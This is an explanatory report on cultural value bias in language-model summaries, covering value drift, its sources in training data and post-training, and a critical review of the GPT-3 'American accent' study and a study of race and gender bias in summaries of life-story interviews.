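# Cultural value bias in language-model summaries and decision support

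## How values enter summaries and recommendations

People in many countries now use language models to summarize documents and get advice, and both uses involve cultural values. A cultural value is a belief, common in a population, about what matters or how people ought to live. Examples include beliefs about how much grown children owe their ageing parents and how freely people may choose a career. Cultural value bias is a systematic tendency in a model's output to favour the values of some populations over others.

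### What a summary can change

In an invented example, the council of a farming village issues this statement: "We owe our parents care in their old age. Each household will keep one grown child in the village to look after them. When that is settled, the others may take what work they like, where they like."

A faithful summary might read, "Children owe their parents care, so each household must keep one grown child in the village. The others may work where they like." Another might read, "Young people may work where they like, as long as each household keeps one grown child in the village to give the parents the care they are owed."

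The second version contains the same rule and condition, so a clause-by-clause check against the statement would find no errors. But readers would conclude that the council cares most about freedom and treats the parents as a proviso, which reverses the council's priorities. This is an example of value drift, in which a summary endorses different values from its source text or ranks different values highest.

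The same statement can be misreported in other ways, which need different checks. "Each household must keep two grown children in the village" is a factual error that a quick look at the source will reveal. "Young people may take work elsewhere" is true but omits the rule about staying, which a checker will notice only by asking what is missing. "The council is holding back a child from every household to nurse the old" keeps the rule but changes the framing, meaning the wording and selection that present the same facts in a favourable, unfavourable or neutral light. Omissions and changes of framing often come with value drift, but not always. The hostile version, for example, still makes it clear that the council puts parents first.

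Value drift resembles a factual error, since the council's priorities are themselves a fact, but it is harder to detect. A summary that stated outright that the council ranks choice above duty would be false. Summaries usually only imply a ranking, through what comes first and what ends up in a subordinate clause, so a fact-checker has no sentence to mark as wrong.

### Where the values come from

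A language model predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. It writes by adding one such piece and predicting again. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Nobody deliberately adds values at this stage, but the text reflects the values of the people who wrote it, and some populations wrote far more of it than others.

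*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports the shares of 24 languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in the paper as a stand-in for training text. English makes up 44.8% of the text. Japanese makes up 5.2% and Hindi 0.19%, although Hindi has about 609 million speakers and Japanese has 126 million. Models tend to mention more countries when they answer questions about culture in a language with a larger share (a rank correlation of 0.84). The correlation cannot establish the cause, because languages with little web text also differ from English in many other ways.

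Developers then put the base model through post-training, which makes it follow instructions and behave as they intend. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe the two usual stages. The model first trains on instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of responses with one marked as better (preference optimisation). To see when training shapes the views a model expresses, the researchers trained several small models and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Another model, GPT-4o, classed each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

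The models' views changed mostly during fine-tuning, and early on. One Llama model, trained on a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, became much more neutral on immigration. Its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of the training. When the same base model was trained instead on a machine-written set of tasks called Alpaca, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15, while its neutrality hardly increased. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach a view on immigration. The models picked up the views in the examples, which were 72% neutral in the WildChat sample and 67% supportive in the Alpaca sample.

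Preference optimisation changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses in the standard datasets differ mostly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose responses took opposite sides, one common training method raised support for immigration by 0.53, so this stage can change a model's views when the paired responses differ in stance. They call any such change during training "value drift", whereas this report uses the term only for a change between a source and its summary. Their topics are political controversies, which overlap with cultural values but are not the same.

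Post-training is not the only source of value bias. Some preference methods rely on a reward model, a second model that scores responses, which developers usually build from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value biases in reward models back to the models they started from. In controlled experiments, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and data. However, both starting models had been through instruction training, so these runs cannot fully separate the effects of web text from those of early post-training.

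Values also enter through shortening, even if the model has no bias. A 200-word summary of a long article must leave out most of the text, and strong language is easy to lose. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of a news agency report that quoted campaigners' harsh condemnation of a US climate plan. A summary that said "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate but would lose the harshness of their condemnation.

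Eight media and communication experts rated summaries of 24 articles from 1 to 5 on how well they kept the original's moral framing. Summaries from a plain request scored 2.83. The best method, which gave the model a list of the article's morally charged words and asked it to keep them, scored 3.96. An automatic measure of factual consistency gave the two methods nearly the same score (3.76 against 3.70 for the same model), so a developer using only that measure would have seen no problem. Lay readers saw a smaller difference, 3.15 against 3.40.

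Asking a model for more moral language can lead it to add such language to neutral passages. When the model had to find the morally charged words itself, 23% of the experts' comments on its summaries were about these additions. The articles were in English and mostly about American matters, and the ratings concern moral wording, which is only one of the ways a text can express values.

### Japan, the United States and post-training

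The most direct comparison of base and post-trained models comes from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues. They wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, covering 66 subjects from mythology to trade. The questions named no place, so a model had to choose a country as its example. They put the questions to eight widely used models in 24 languages and used another model to list the countries in each answer. About two thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Excluding those, Japan was mentioned most often on average, followed by the United States. In English, Japan still led even though the US counts as a home country, with 2,893 mentions in 10,560 answers compared with 2,028 for the US.

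They then put the same questions, in English only, to the base and post-trained versions of eight open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba.

| Average per model, 1,320 questions | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Answers mentioning the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Answers mentioning India | 146 | 92 |
| Answers mentioning China | 70 | 97 |
| Answers mentioning Russia | 26 | 3 |
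| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Different countries mentioned | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness (1 = all mentioned equally often) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

On average, the post-trained models mention more countries but distribute those mentions less evenly. The number of countries rose in six of the eight models, and evenness fell in seven. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe a shift towards Japan and the United States in every model family. Their counts support this for Japan, which gained mentions in all eight models. The evidence for the United States is weaker, because its mentions rose in four models and fell in the other four. Base models also left far more questions unanswered, which lowers their raw counts. As a share of answered questions, Japan rises from about 14% to 26%, while the United States falls from about 28% to 26%. China's increase comes entirely from Alibaba's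 three models, and it declined in the other five. A developer's home country may have more influence than the study's discussion of homogenisation suggests.

The researchers could also see when the change happened in four OLMo models, because the developers publish intermediate versions. In the largest model, the number of answers mentioning Japan rose from 61 to 361 after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 221 by the end of training. This timing agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found.

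Base models do not reliably answer a question without examples, so the researchers first showed them worked examples in which the answer picks a country, which complicates the method. When they gave the same examples to three post-trained OLMo models, the preference for Japan, the United States and India largely remained.

The study measures which countries a model mentions, not which values it endorses. A model that illustrates every answer about craft with Japanese pottery might still give advice about leaving home that reflects American values, or the reverse. But the figures do show that post-training can change a model's default picture of the world without anyone asking for it.

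In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found a clearer American tilt by instead asking models for facts that vary by country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming the country. Across 32 models and 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer. Some countries share that answer (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21), so the researchers calculated that it would be right 26% of the time anyway and counted only the difference as bias.

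In a separate comparison that used the same prompt format for both, post-trained models leaned further towards the United States than their base versions did. This is probably because post-trained models list several possible answers to be helpful, and the extra one is very often American. Mor-Lan and colleagues state that they tested facts, not values.

### When a summary becomes a decision

Decision support is output that a person uses to make a decision, such as a recommendation or a ranking. A recommendation is designed for this use, while a summary becomes decision support when someone acts on it without reading the source.

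Suppose a district officer has money for either a visiting nurse or a bus to the nearest town, and she reads summaries of thirty village statements to decide. She reads in the reversed version that one village wants its young people to be able to leave, so she pays for the bus. No model recommended the bus, and she had no reason to open the original statement because nothing in the summary looked wrong.

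A recommendation is harder to check for bias than a summary because there is no source text to compare it with. If a man asks a model whether to take a job abroad while his mother is ill, a researcher who wants to call the answer biased needs a standard from outside the exchange. Researchers usually choose local values, meaning the values reported by the people a decision affects. In practice, they mostly estimate these from a national survey.

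### The World Values Survey

That survey is usually the World Values Survey, which academic teams have repeated in many countries since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, surveyed 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, or roughly 1,500 in each, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. Interviewers question people aged 18 or over, mostly face to face, whatever their nationality or language. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, so speakers of less common languages may have to answer in a second language.

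The questions are short. In one, respondents rate how far they agree that "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents", on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In another, they pick up to five of eleven qualities that children might learn at home, such as independence and obedience. Interviewers read the questions exactly as written and explain that no answer is right or wrong.

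Researchers who compare a model with a country often reduce the country's answers to an average, which may not describe anyone there. If half of a country strongly agrees with the statement about caring for parents (scored 1) and the other half strongly disagrees (scored 5), the mean is 3, the same as in a country where everyone is neutral. Advice based on that mean would suit the second country but no one in the first. *You will take care of me when I am old* examines one such difference within countries, using European data on the same statement to compare support among women and men. Views in the invented village might also be far from its national average.

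"Bias" here means a tilt relative to a stated reference point, which may or may not be a fault. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a model that answered a question on a scale of 1 to 10 with 7 almost every time, whichever of 63 invented people it was supposed to be. The average survey answer was 6.4 among Slovaks, 6.7 among Americans and 2.8 among Chinese respondents. The model's answer is nearly unbiased relative to the Slovak or American average but badly biased relative to the Chinese one, and no single answer could have been close to all three. The survey also asks which groups people would not want as neighbours, including people of a different race. Where most respondents named such a group, a model that declined to agree would be biased relative to the survey, but few people would want its developer to correct that.

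## GPT-3's summaries of laws, speeches and philosophy

The village council is invented, but researchers have seen a language model reverse the values of a real law when summarizing it. In 2021 a team of seven asked GPT-3, then the most prominent model of the American company OpenAI, to summarize texts from several countries. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) reported that some summaries expressed different values from their sources, often values dominant in the United States. The team returned to the raw outputs in 2025 and published a longer account, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), in *AI and Ethics*.

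Nobody can repeat the experiment, because the GPT-3 of 2021, a base model with some content filters around it, no longer exists in that form. OpenAI was also changing the model during the tests without saying how. The team noticed a clear improvement in July 2021, so two summaries of the same text may have come from different versions.

GPT-3's training text was 93% English, about twice English's share of the web as a whole. French made up 1.8%, German 1.5%, Spanish 0.8% and Italian 0.6%. The text contained about 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones, a ratio of more than 900 to 1. Johnson and colleagues expected a model trained on this text to shift the values in foreign texts towards those of the people who wrote most of its training data.

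### How the team ran the test

Between them, the seven researchers were citizens or residents of ten countries and spoke six languages. Each chose texts, mostly laws, political speeches and philosophy, from places they knew. A text had to be public and express a clear value. The researchers preferred values at odds with majority opinion in the United States, so the sample was meant to provoke drift.

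They used two ready-made prompts from OpenAI. One adds "tl;dr:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of the passage. The other presents the passage as something a second grader, a child of seven or eight, has asked about. With a base model, both prompts work by making a summary the most likely text to come next, though neither is quite an instruction.

The team used Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. The journal article gives a temperature of 0.3 for its main examples, while the preprint gives an average of about 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others, so the same prompt can produce different summaries. The team also raised the maximum length from 60 tokens to between 150 and 250, and added penalties for repetition.

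According to the journal article, the researchers ran each English text six times, three times with each prompt, and texts in other languages ten to twelve times. The preprint reports three to five runs per test. After each round, the researchers discussed the outputs and decided together whether the values had changed. They set incoherent outputs aside and compared the changed values with the World Values Survey and opinion polls. They all knew the hypothesis, and because they did not rate the outputs separately first, there is no way to know how often two of them would have agreed.

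### The firearms law

Australia tightened its gun laws within months of a gunman killing 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. The team gave GPT-3 the opening of a firearms act from that year. Under the act, gun ownership is "a privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety". The act's aims include banning most automatic and self-loading rifles and shotguns, and requiring licence holders to prove a "genuine reason" for having a firearm.

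The law puts public safety above owning a gun, and four of the six summaries kept this ranking reasonably well. Another blamed the Greens, a party in Australia's parliament. The remaining one reversed the ranking and put the individual's right to a gun above everything else. It began accurately, with the ban and the "genuine reason" rule, but then predicted the confiscation of all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to get their representatives to vote against the bill.

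Here GPT-3 added sentences that have no basis in the source, and a fact-checker would have flagged the first of them. This is a cruder change than the one in the village example, where only the order of importance changed.

The added sentences also read less like a summary than like a campaign message that might follow a description of a gun law on a website. A base model is prone to this because nothing in particular makes it stop when the summary is finished. The team's longer limit let it continue. At the original 60 tokens, this output would probably have broken off in its second sentence, before the appeal to voters. It was still a real failure, because someone who had asked for a summary would have received gun-rights campaigning. But post-training teaches later models to answer a request and then stop, so this kind of failure is a poor guide to how they behave.

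### De Beauvoir, Merkel and French secularism

GPT-3's summaries of the other texts drifted from the originals more often. One text was a two-sentence passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* (1949) that mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists him intelligently and then gives in. The team ran the passage six times in English and three times in French, and judged that only three of the nine outputs kept her criticism. One of the others was dating advice claiming that women find nice men boring and want dangerous ones. Another repeatedly stated that Western men want equals and Western women want superiors.

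A French output copied the passage and added that the text was a call to rape. This addition treats the fantasy as de Beauvoir's own opinion and condemns it. A person who read the passage without the rest of the book might make the same mistake, because it contains few signs of irony. Johnson and colleagues connect the output with a poll in which 25% of Americans, but only 8% of French people, agreed that women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. The connection is hard to follow, since people who doubt such claims seem the least likely to call a feminist classic a call to rape.

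In French, the team also had to choose between a male and a female second grader in the prompt. With the male version, GPT-3 inserted a "ne" into the passage, which made it say that the ideal woman does *not* submit freely. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was sensitive to gendered language. It may have been, but three French runs at a temperature above zero are too few to distinguish the effect of one word in the prompt from chance.

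The researchers ran an excerpt from Angela Merkel's 2015 remarks on refugees twenty times because the outputs kept changing. The journal article reports six faithful outputs, ten that drifted and five that were nonsensical or irrelevant, which adds up to twenty-one. *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson's (2026) doctoral thesis, gives five faithful outputs, which brings the total to twenty. On either count, half of the outputs drifted. In one, the speaker favours limiting immigration. In another, Germans should treat refugees well because the refugees might otherwise become dangerous.

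A third output says that Germany cannot take in everyone and must decide who comes. It first rephrases Merkel sympathetically and closes the quotation marks. It then continues, "I then went on to explain to him", and the restrictive lines follow. The second-grader prompt had set up an adult talking to a child, and GPT-3 kept writing the adult's part after the summary of Merkel had ended, so the new values belong to an invented parent.

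The excerpt may also not express the value the team was looking for. The researchers took its message to be that rich countries have a moral obligation to admit refugees, but the German passage they print does not include that claim. In it, Merkel describes what people fleeing Syria, Eritrea and northern Iraq endure, and says that the principles for dealing with those who arrive come from the German constitution. The team knew the rest of the speech, including its famous line, "Wir schaffen das" ("We can do this"). The outputs that called for limiting immigration were still very different from the excerpt, but the excerpt is milder than the team's description of it.

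GPT-3 summarized a 2003 French official report least faithfully. The report describes secularism as a principle that unites the nation and protects individual freedom, and only one of twelve outputs kept that view. One output said that the French government "is not a democracy" and feared the rise of Islamism. Another said that many people agree Muslims are a threat to France.

### Texts written by many countries

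GPT-3 summarized international documents more faithfully. One test passage, from the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, gives women and men the same right to decide how many children to have and when. Seven of eight outputs kept that right. The team judged that GPT-3 also preserved the message of a passage about the environmental harm AI can do, from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, though the article gives no count.

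| Source text | Outputs | Faithful, in the team's view | Example of a changed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 | Self-defence outranks public safety |
| De Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 | Criticism of male fantasy becomes dating advice |
| Merkel on refugees | 20 | 5 or 6 | Sympathy becomes a case for limits |
| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 | A shared principle becomes a defence against Muslims |
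| UN convention on women | 8 | 7 | The UN's opinions on women are "all bad" |

Johnson and colleagues suggest two explanations. Having authors from many countries may make any single culture's phrasing less prominent, or the settled legal language of such documents may give a model less to reinterpret. They propose that developers use texts like these as reference points when training and testing models.

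The evidence for this stability is weak. The 2022 preprint lists the same UN convention among the texts whose values changed, and reports that the outputs leaned towards "pro-life" views. After the team re-examined its data, the convention became the main example of a text whose values stayed the same. One of the outputs apparently counted as faithful says that abortion is a human right, which the passage does not mention.

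The UNESCO result is doubtful for a different reason. The passage requires everyone involved with AI to obey environmental law and reduce AI's footprint. Johnson writes in her thesis that a faithful summary should keep this language of obligation, while one that drifts would soften it into general talk of technological promise. By that standard, several of the seven summaries she prints drifted. One calls AI "a powerful tool for tackling climate change" and another says that its future is bright. Three treat AI's energy use as a problem to solve, but none of the seven mentions the law.

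The UN convention scored seven out of eight, and the firearms law, which is also legal prose in English, scored four out of six. Chance could explain a gap that small. The texts that did much worse were originally in French or German, so the original language may matter as much as the number of countries that helped write the text.

### Whether the new values were American

GPT-3 clearly changed the values of some texts, and it did so at least half the time for the texts on de Beauvoir, Merkel and French secularism. This evidence is not enough to support the titles' claim that the new values were American.

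The study's main gap is that it had no control set of texts expressing mainstream American values, so Johnson and colleagues cannot say whether GPT-3 would have distorted a defence of gun rights just as often. Their choice of texts makes this worse, because when a text conflicts with American majority opinion, almost any loss of its original value will look like a shift towards American values.

The preprint also tested two American texts, both by activists. GPT-3 preserved the values of a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement, but not those of Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet", for which it repeatedly produced the line that the Democrats are the party of the Ku Klux Klan. The preprint reports that the shift was often "less pronounced" when the author was American, but gives no numbers. The Malcolm X outputs suggest that GPT-3 could also replace an American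 text with an American partisan slogan.

"American values" is itself a loose description of the output. In the 2019 poll that the team cites, 47% of Americans said that protecting the right to own guns mattered more than controlling gun ownership. The figure was 81% among Republicans and 21% among Democrats. The reversed summary matches the slightly smaller side of an American debate.

Some outputs may have come from debates outside the United States rather than American ones. In a 2016 poll, 85% of Australians said that their gun laws were about right or too weak, but a minority may have thought them too strict and written about it online. The output that blamed the Greens suggests that GPT-3 had learned something about Australian politics. The Merkel outputs were in German, and Germans were arguing about limits on immigration in 2015.

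In the Spanish test, the oddest case, a minister's speech presents feminism and the LGBT movement as allies, while GPT-3's output describes them as different struggles. Johnson and colleagues link this to American distrust of the women's movement. But the output reads like a Spanish feminist's complaint that the minister has neglected feminist demands and cut budgets for the fight against male violence.

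One of GPT-3's outputs on French secularism criticizes the French state as undemocratic, and the other treats Muslims as a threat. Johnson and colleagues attribute the drift both to American ideas of religious freedom and to American fears after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Together, these would explain outputs that point in opposite directions, so neither output is a strong test of the explanation.

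The survey comparisons are also inconclusive. When asked to choose between freedom and security, 69.5% of Americans chose freedom, but so did 51.2% of Australians. On immigration, the article reports that 32% of Americans believed it increases unemployment, while 49.9% of Germans disagreed that it does. These figures count different answers, so the two countries might not differ. For example, 32% of Germans could also have agreed, with the rest unsure. A second comparison, on whether employers should favour their own nationals, has the same problem.

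Other research suggests that GPT-3's values resemble those of a wider region than the United States. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of five OpenAI models, including GPT-3, with national survey data. All five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Australia is in the first group, and researchers usually put Germany in the second. Answering survey questions is a different task from summarizing, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that GPT-3 pulled Australian and German texts towards a distinctly American position. The 93% figure doesn't resolve this, because it measures only the share of text in English, which Britons, Indians and Australians also write.

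Finally, GPT-3 was weak in several of the languages, and the researchers found that its summaries became less reliable the further a language was from English. It turned a speech by Lithuania's president into garbled history, and the researchers tested Lithuanian mainly through English translations. If a model cannot follow a text, its summary will lose the text's values regardless of any bias in the model. Translation can also introduce errors. In the article's main table, the English version of Merkel's passage says that most people know the exhaustion of flight, whereas in the German she says that most, fortunately, do not.

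### The case for studying rare outputs

Johnson and colleagues expected readers to accuse them of cherry-picking, and they defend their method by comparing it to beachcombing, in which the researcher picks up whatever is worth examining. They argue that a language model can produce many different texts from one prompt and that an average hides the unlikely ones. They add that even a rare failure matters when millions of people use a system. They also point out that statisticians learn from outliers and social scientists from single cases, and they treat a change in one run out of six as meaningful evidence of drift.

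This is a sound defence of looking for failures. A single summary that turns a gun law into a campaign against gun laws proves that GPT-3 could make this error. Developers would want to know about it even if it happened once in ten thousand runs.

It is a much weaker basis for estimating how often drift happens. One reversal in six runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 64% for the true rate. The threshold of one in six is also less strict than it sounds, because a text tested six times meets it if even one output changes. If a model altered one summary in ten, in no particular direction, about 47% of texts would still meet the threshold.

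The journal article partly makes a better argument. In its methods section, Johnson and colleagues say that they rely on differences that recur across texts and do not treat single outputs as evidence of the model's values. Drift did recur, and it was not rare in the French and German cases. The firearms summary, which they use most often to illustrate the American accent, is the one that depends most on the defence of rare outputs.

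### A test for current models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 to measure how often they change the values of a law or a speech, and in which direction. Johnson's thesis presents the GPT-3 results as a record of a system that no longer exists. Current models probably produce fewer campaign messages in place of summaries. It is harder to guess whether they also make fewer subtle reversals, like the one in the village example.

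*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), one of the closest recent studies, examines 54 outputs from Claude Sonnet and Gemini on Rajasthani, Tamil and Bengali oral traditions. It converts each output into numbers that represent its meaning and checks whether it is closer to reference passages from its own tradition or from the other two. For every tradition and model, the outputs were on average closer to their own tradition. But there were only 10 to 21 reference passages per tradition, and names such as "Marwar" occur in both the prompts and the Rajasthani references, which could raise the similarity by itself. The comparison also doesn't measure values, since an output could closely resemble a tradition's stories and still change what they praise. Liscio and colleagues' ratings of moral framing are more relevant to that question, but they did not test for a shift towards one country's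 values.

A controlled test would start with pairs of texts that differ mainly in the value they put first. One might be the preamble to a gun law that ranks public safety above ownership, and its twin a preamble of the same length and style that ranks ownership above safety. The model summarizes both. The measure of interest is the difference between two error rates:

directional drift = share of safety-first texts summarized as ownership-first − share of ownership-first texts summarized as safety-first

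If both shares are 15%, the difference is zero, and the model makes errors without leaning either way. If the first is 15% and the second is 3%, the model leans towards ownership by 12 percentage points. The GPT-3 study measured only the first share.

Evidence from several topics would be needed to show that such a lean is American. If a model favoured personal liberty in general, it would look American on guns. Religion could help to distinguish that preference from American values, because Americans are on average more religious than Australians or Britons. A model with American values should lean towards the American side on both guns and religion.

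The number of texts matters more than the number of runs per text. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 20% one takes about 200 summaries on each side. Two hundred summaries of one gun law would mostly show how GPT-3 summarizes that law, so the researchers would need many pairs of texts and only a few runs of each.

Judges should not know which version of a text a summary comes from. Each judge would read a summary and say which value it puts first before discussing it with anyone. Other judges would do the same for the source, using only the passage that the model received, which would avoid the difficulty with Merkel's speech. Judges should come from the countries concerned and from elsewhere, and the researchers should report how often they agree. Human editors change emphasis too, so a set of summaries written by people would show how much change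 is normal.

To separate the model's values from its language skills, the researchers could run every text in both its original language and a checked translation, then ask a few factual questions about each summary. They would separately count summaries that also get the facts wrong. With an open model, they could also compare the base and post-trained versions, cutting off the base model's output where the summary ends to exclude any comments it adds from an invented parent or campaigner.

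Researchers should publish all the outputs, including the dull ones, with the exact model version and the dates of the runs. GPT-3 changed noticeably within a few months in 2021, and the team could tell only from the quality of its answers.

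## Summaries of American life stories

The GPT-3 team read and discussed every output, which works for a few dozen summaries but not for thousands. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) used formulas to compare up to 2,310 summaries with their sources, then asked psychology researchers to check a small sample. The study is about race and gender within the United States, not national culture, but its methods would also work on texts from different countries.

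The team consists of computer scientists at Columbia University and psychologists at Northwestern University. The psychologists study how people make sense of their lives, normally by reading long interviews closely and looking for recurring themes. A model could cover far more interviews, and the team wanted to know how using one would change a study's conclusions.

### The interviews and the prompts

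The interviews come from a project in which psychologists questioned the same Americans every year from 2008 to 2017. Subbiah and colleagues used the part of each person's first interview in which they describe their life as chapters of a book. This part averages about 3,500 words, about 3,000 of them spoken by the interviewee. Of the 154 interviewees, 57% are white and 43% Black, and 64% are women. The archive is not on the public web, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

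To protect the interviewees' privacy, the researchers could use only open models run on secure computers. They chose two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a Qwen model from Alibaba with 7 billion. All three have been through post-training and are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

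The prompt asked for a summary of five to seven sentences on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?", followed by a list of the person's core values. The researchers treated the listed values as themes. Each model summarized each interview five times with this prompt, then five more times with a version that added a sentence giving the person's race and gender.

### Four ways to measure a change

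The simplest measure is word overlap. ROUGE-1 gives the share of a summary's words that also occur in the interview, so a 120-word summary that takes 90 of its words from the interview scores 0.75. ROUGE-L also takes word order into account. A low score means that the model has replaced the person's words with its own, but a summary can score high and still misrepresent the person's values. For example, the two summaries of the village council's statement use nearly the same words, yet one reverses the council's priorities.

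BERTScore measures similarity of meaning. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore then matches each word in the summary to the closest word in the interview and averages the similarity of the matches. "Mom" and "mother" count as close, though ROUGE would not match them. But "love" and "hatred" can also count as fairly close, because people use them in similar sentences. Dialect also affects the score, since the interviews are spoken and the summaries are in standard written English.

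To measure changes in emotional and psychological language, the researchers used three tools that score words. LIWC counts words in categories such as family, work and leisure. VAD rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how powerful). The third tool places words on scales of warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe stereotypes. For each interview, the researchers averaged the scores of the five summaries and calculated:

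change = 2 × (summary score − interview score) ÷ (size of summary score + size of interview score)

If family words make up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the change is 2 × 1 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If the summaries contain no family words, it is −2, the lowest possible value. This makes the measure unstable for rare categories. If a category makes up 0.3% of the interview, five 150-word summaries would contain only two or three of its words on average. If by chance they contain none, the score is −2, the same as if the model had left out the main subject of the person's life.

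The formula can also show a difference between groups when a model writes about everyone in the same way. Suppose one group's interviews have an average valence of 0.5 and another's 0.6, and every summary comes out at 0.7. The formula gives a change of 0.33 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. The model has misrepresented the first group more, but only because that group's interviews were further from the cheerful tone it uses for everyone.

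The last measure covers themes, and here the researchers compared the summaries written with and without the extra sentence. Take one theme and one interviewee. Score 1 if the theme appears in any of the summaries written with the person's race and gender, and 0 if it does not. Do the same for the summaries written without them, and subtract the second score from the first. The average over everyone in the group is the theme shift. Here it is for "personal growth" in five invented interviews:

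| Interview | Summaries listing the theme, without race and gender | Summaries listing the theme, with race and gender | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −1 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −1 |
| E | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +1 |

The scores add up to −1, so the shift is −1 ÷ 5, or −0.2, meaning the theme has become less common in this group by 20 percentage points. Interview B has the largest drop but adds nothing to the total, while a single extra mention in E counts in full. Counting individual summaries would give a larger drop of 28 points, from 11 of 25 to 4 of 25. The paper's chart captions describe an average over the five runs, which would include the drop in B, so the published figures may not follow the formula exactly.

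A theme counts only if the wording matches, so a model that switches from "personal growth" to "self-improvement" appears to have dropped a value even though it has only changed the phrase.

### Results by race and gender

Word overlap between summaries and interviews was similar for all four groups in all three models, but similarity in meaning varied by group. The smaller Llama's summaries of white men's interviews were closer in meaning to the originals than its summaries of Black men's and women's. The larger Llama's summaries were closer for white men than for white women, and Qwen's were least close for Black men. Subbiah and colleagues point to earlier findings that models interpret mainstream white English better, but note that this would not explain the low scores for white women.

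Summaries also raised the share of family and social words more for white people than for Black people. They emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women. White men's stories became more pleasant in tone and gained the most in competence. Black men's stories gained warmth in all three models and dominance in the two Llama models. Psychologists have documented that Americans stereotype Black people as warm but less competent. Some of these differences match that stereotype, but the gain in dominance does not.

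Without the extra sentence, the most common themes were resilience, family and personal growth. Faith appeared more often for Black interviewees, which is probably accurate, since 71% of them call themselves very spiritual, compared with 26% of the white interviewees. Real differences like this are why the study compares each person's summaries with and without race and gender.

When the prompt included demographic details, the larger Llama listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. The smaller Llama listed perseverance less often for Black women. All three models listed self-awareness, growth or personal growth less often for Black men.

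The result for Black men is the most credible of these because it recurred in every model, although any of three themes could produce it. The others are easier to attribute to chance. Twenty themes, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons, and about 12 of them would pass a 5% threshold even if the extra sentence had no effect. The paper describes no correction for multiple comparisons.

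The design also doesn't fully establish what caused the theme shifts. Each story was paired only with its owner's actual race and gender. A swap test, which changes one attribute of an input and compares the outputs, would also have described the Black men as white and the white men as Black. If "personal growth" then disappeared from the white men's stories too, the words "Black man" would be the cause. Without that test, the description may have interacted with something else in the Black men's stories.

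Subbiah and colleagues conclude that these models are less suitable for comparing experiences across races or for studying men's emotions. They also say that many of the shifts are small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

### What the expert readers found

One doctoral student and two undergraduates in psychology, who were already working with the interviews, read eight of them in full, two from each of the four groups. They rated each model's summaries from 1 to 4 on accuracy, warmth and how competent the person seemed, and marked any racial or gender stereotypes.

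| Average rating or share of summaries | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Llama 8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Accuracy, Llama 3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Accuracy, Qwen 7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Competence, Llama 8B | 2.79 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 3.00 |
| Competence, Llama 3B | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.25 |
| Competence, Qwen 7B | 2.96 | 2.92 | 3.25 | 2.62 |
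| Gender stereotypes, Llama 8B | 8% | 33% | 8% | 33% |
| Gender stereotypes, Llama 3B | 0% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Gender stereotypes, Qwen 7B | 21% | 25% | 12% | 33% |
| Racial stereotypes, Llama 8B | 21% | 0% | 8% | 12% |
| Racial stereotypes, Llama 3B | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Racial stereotypes, Qwen 7B | 21% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

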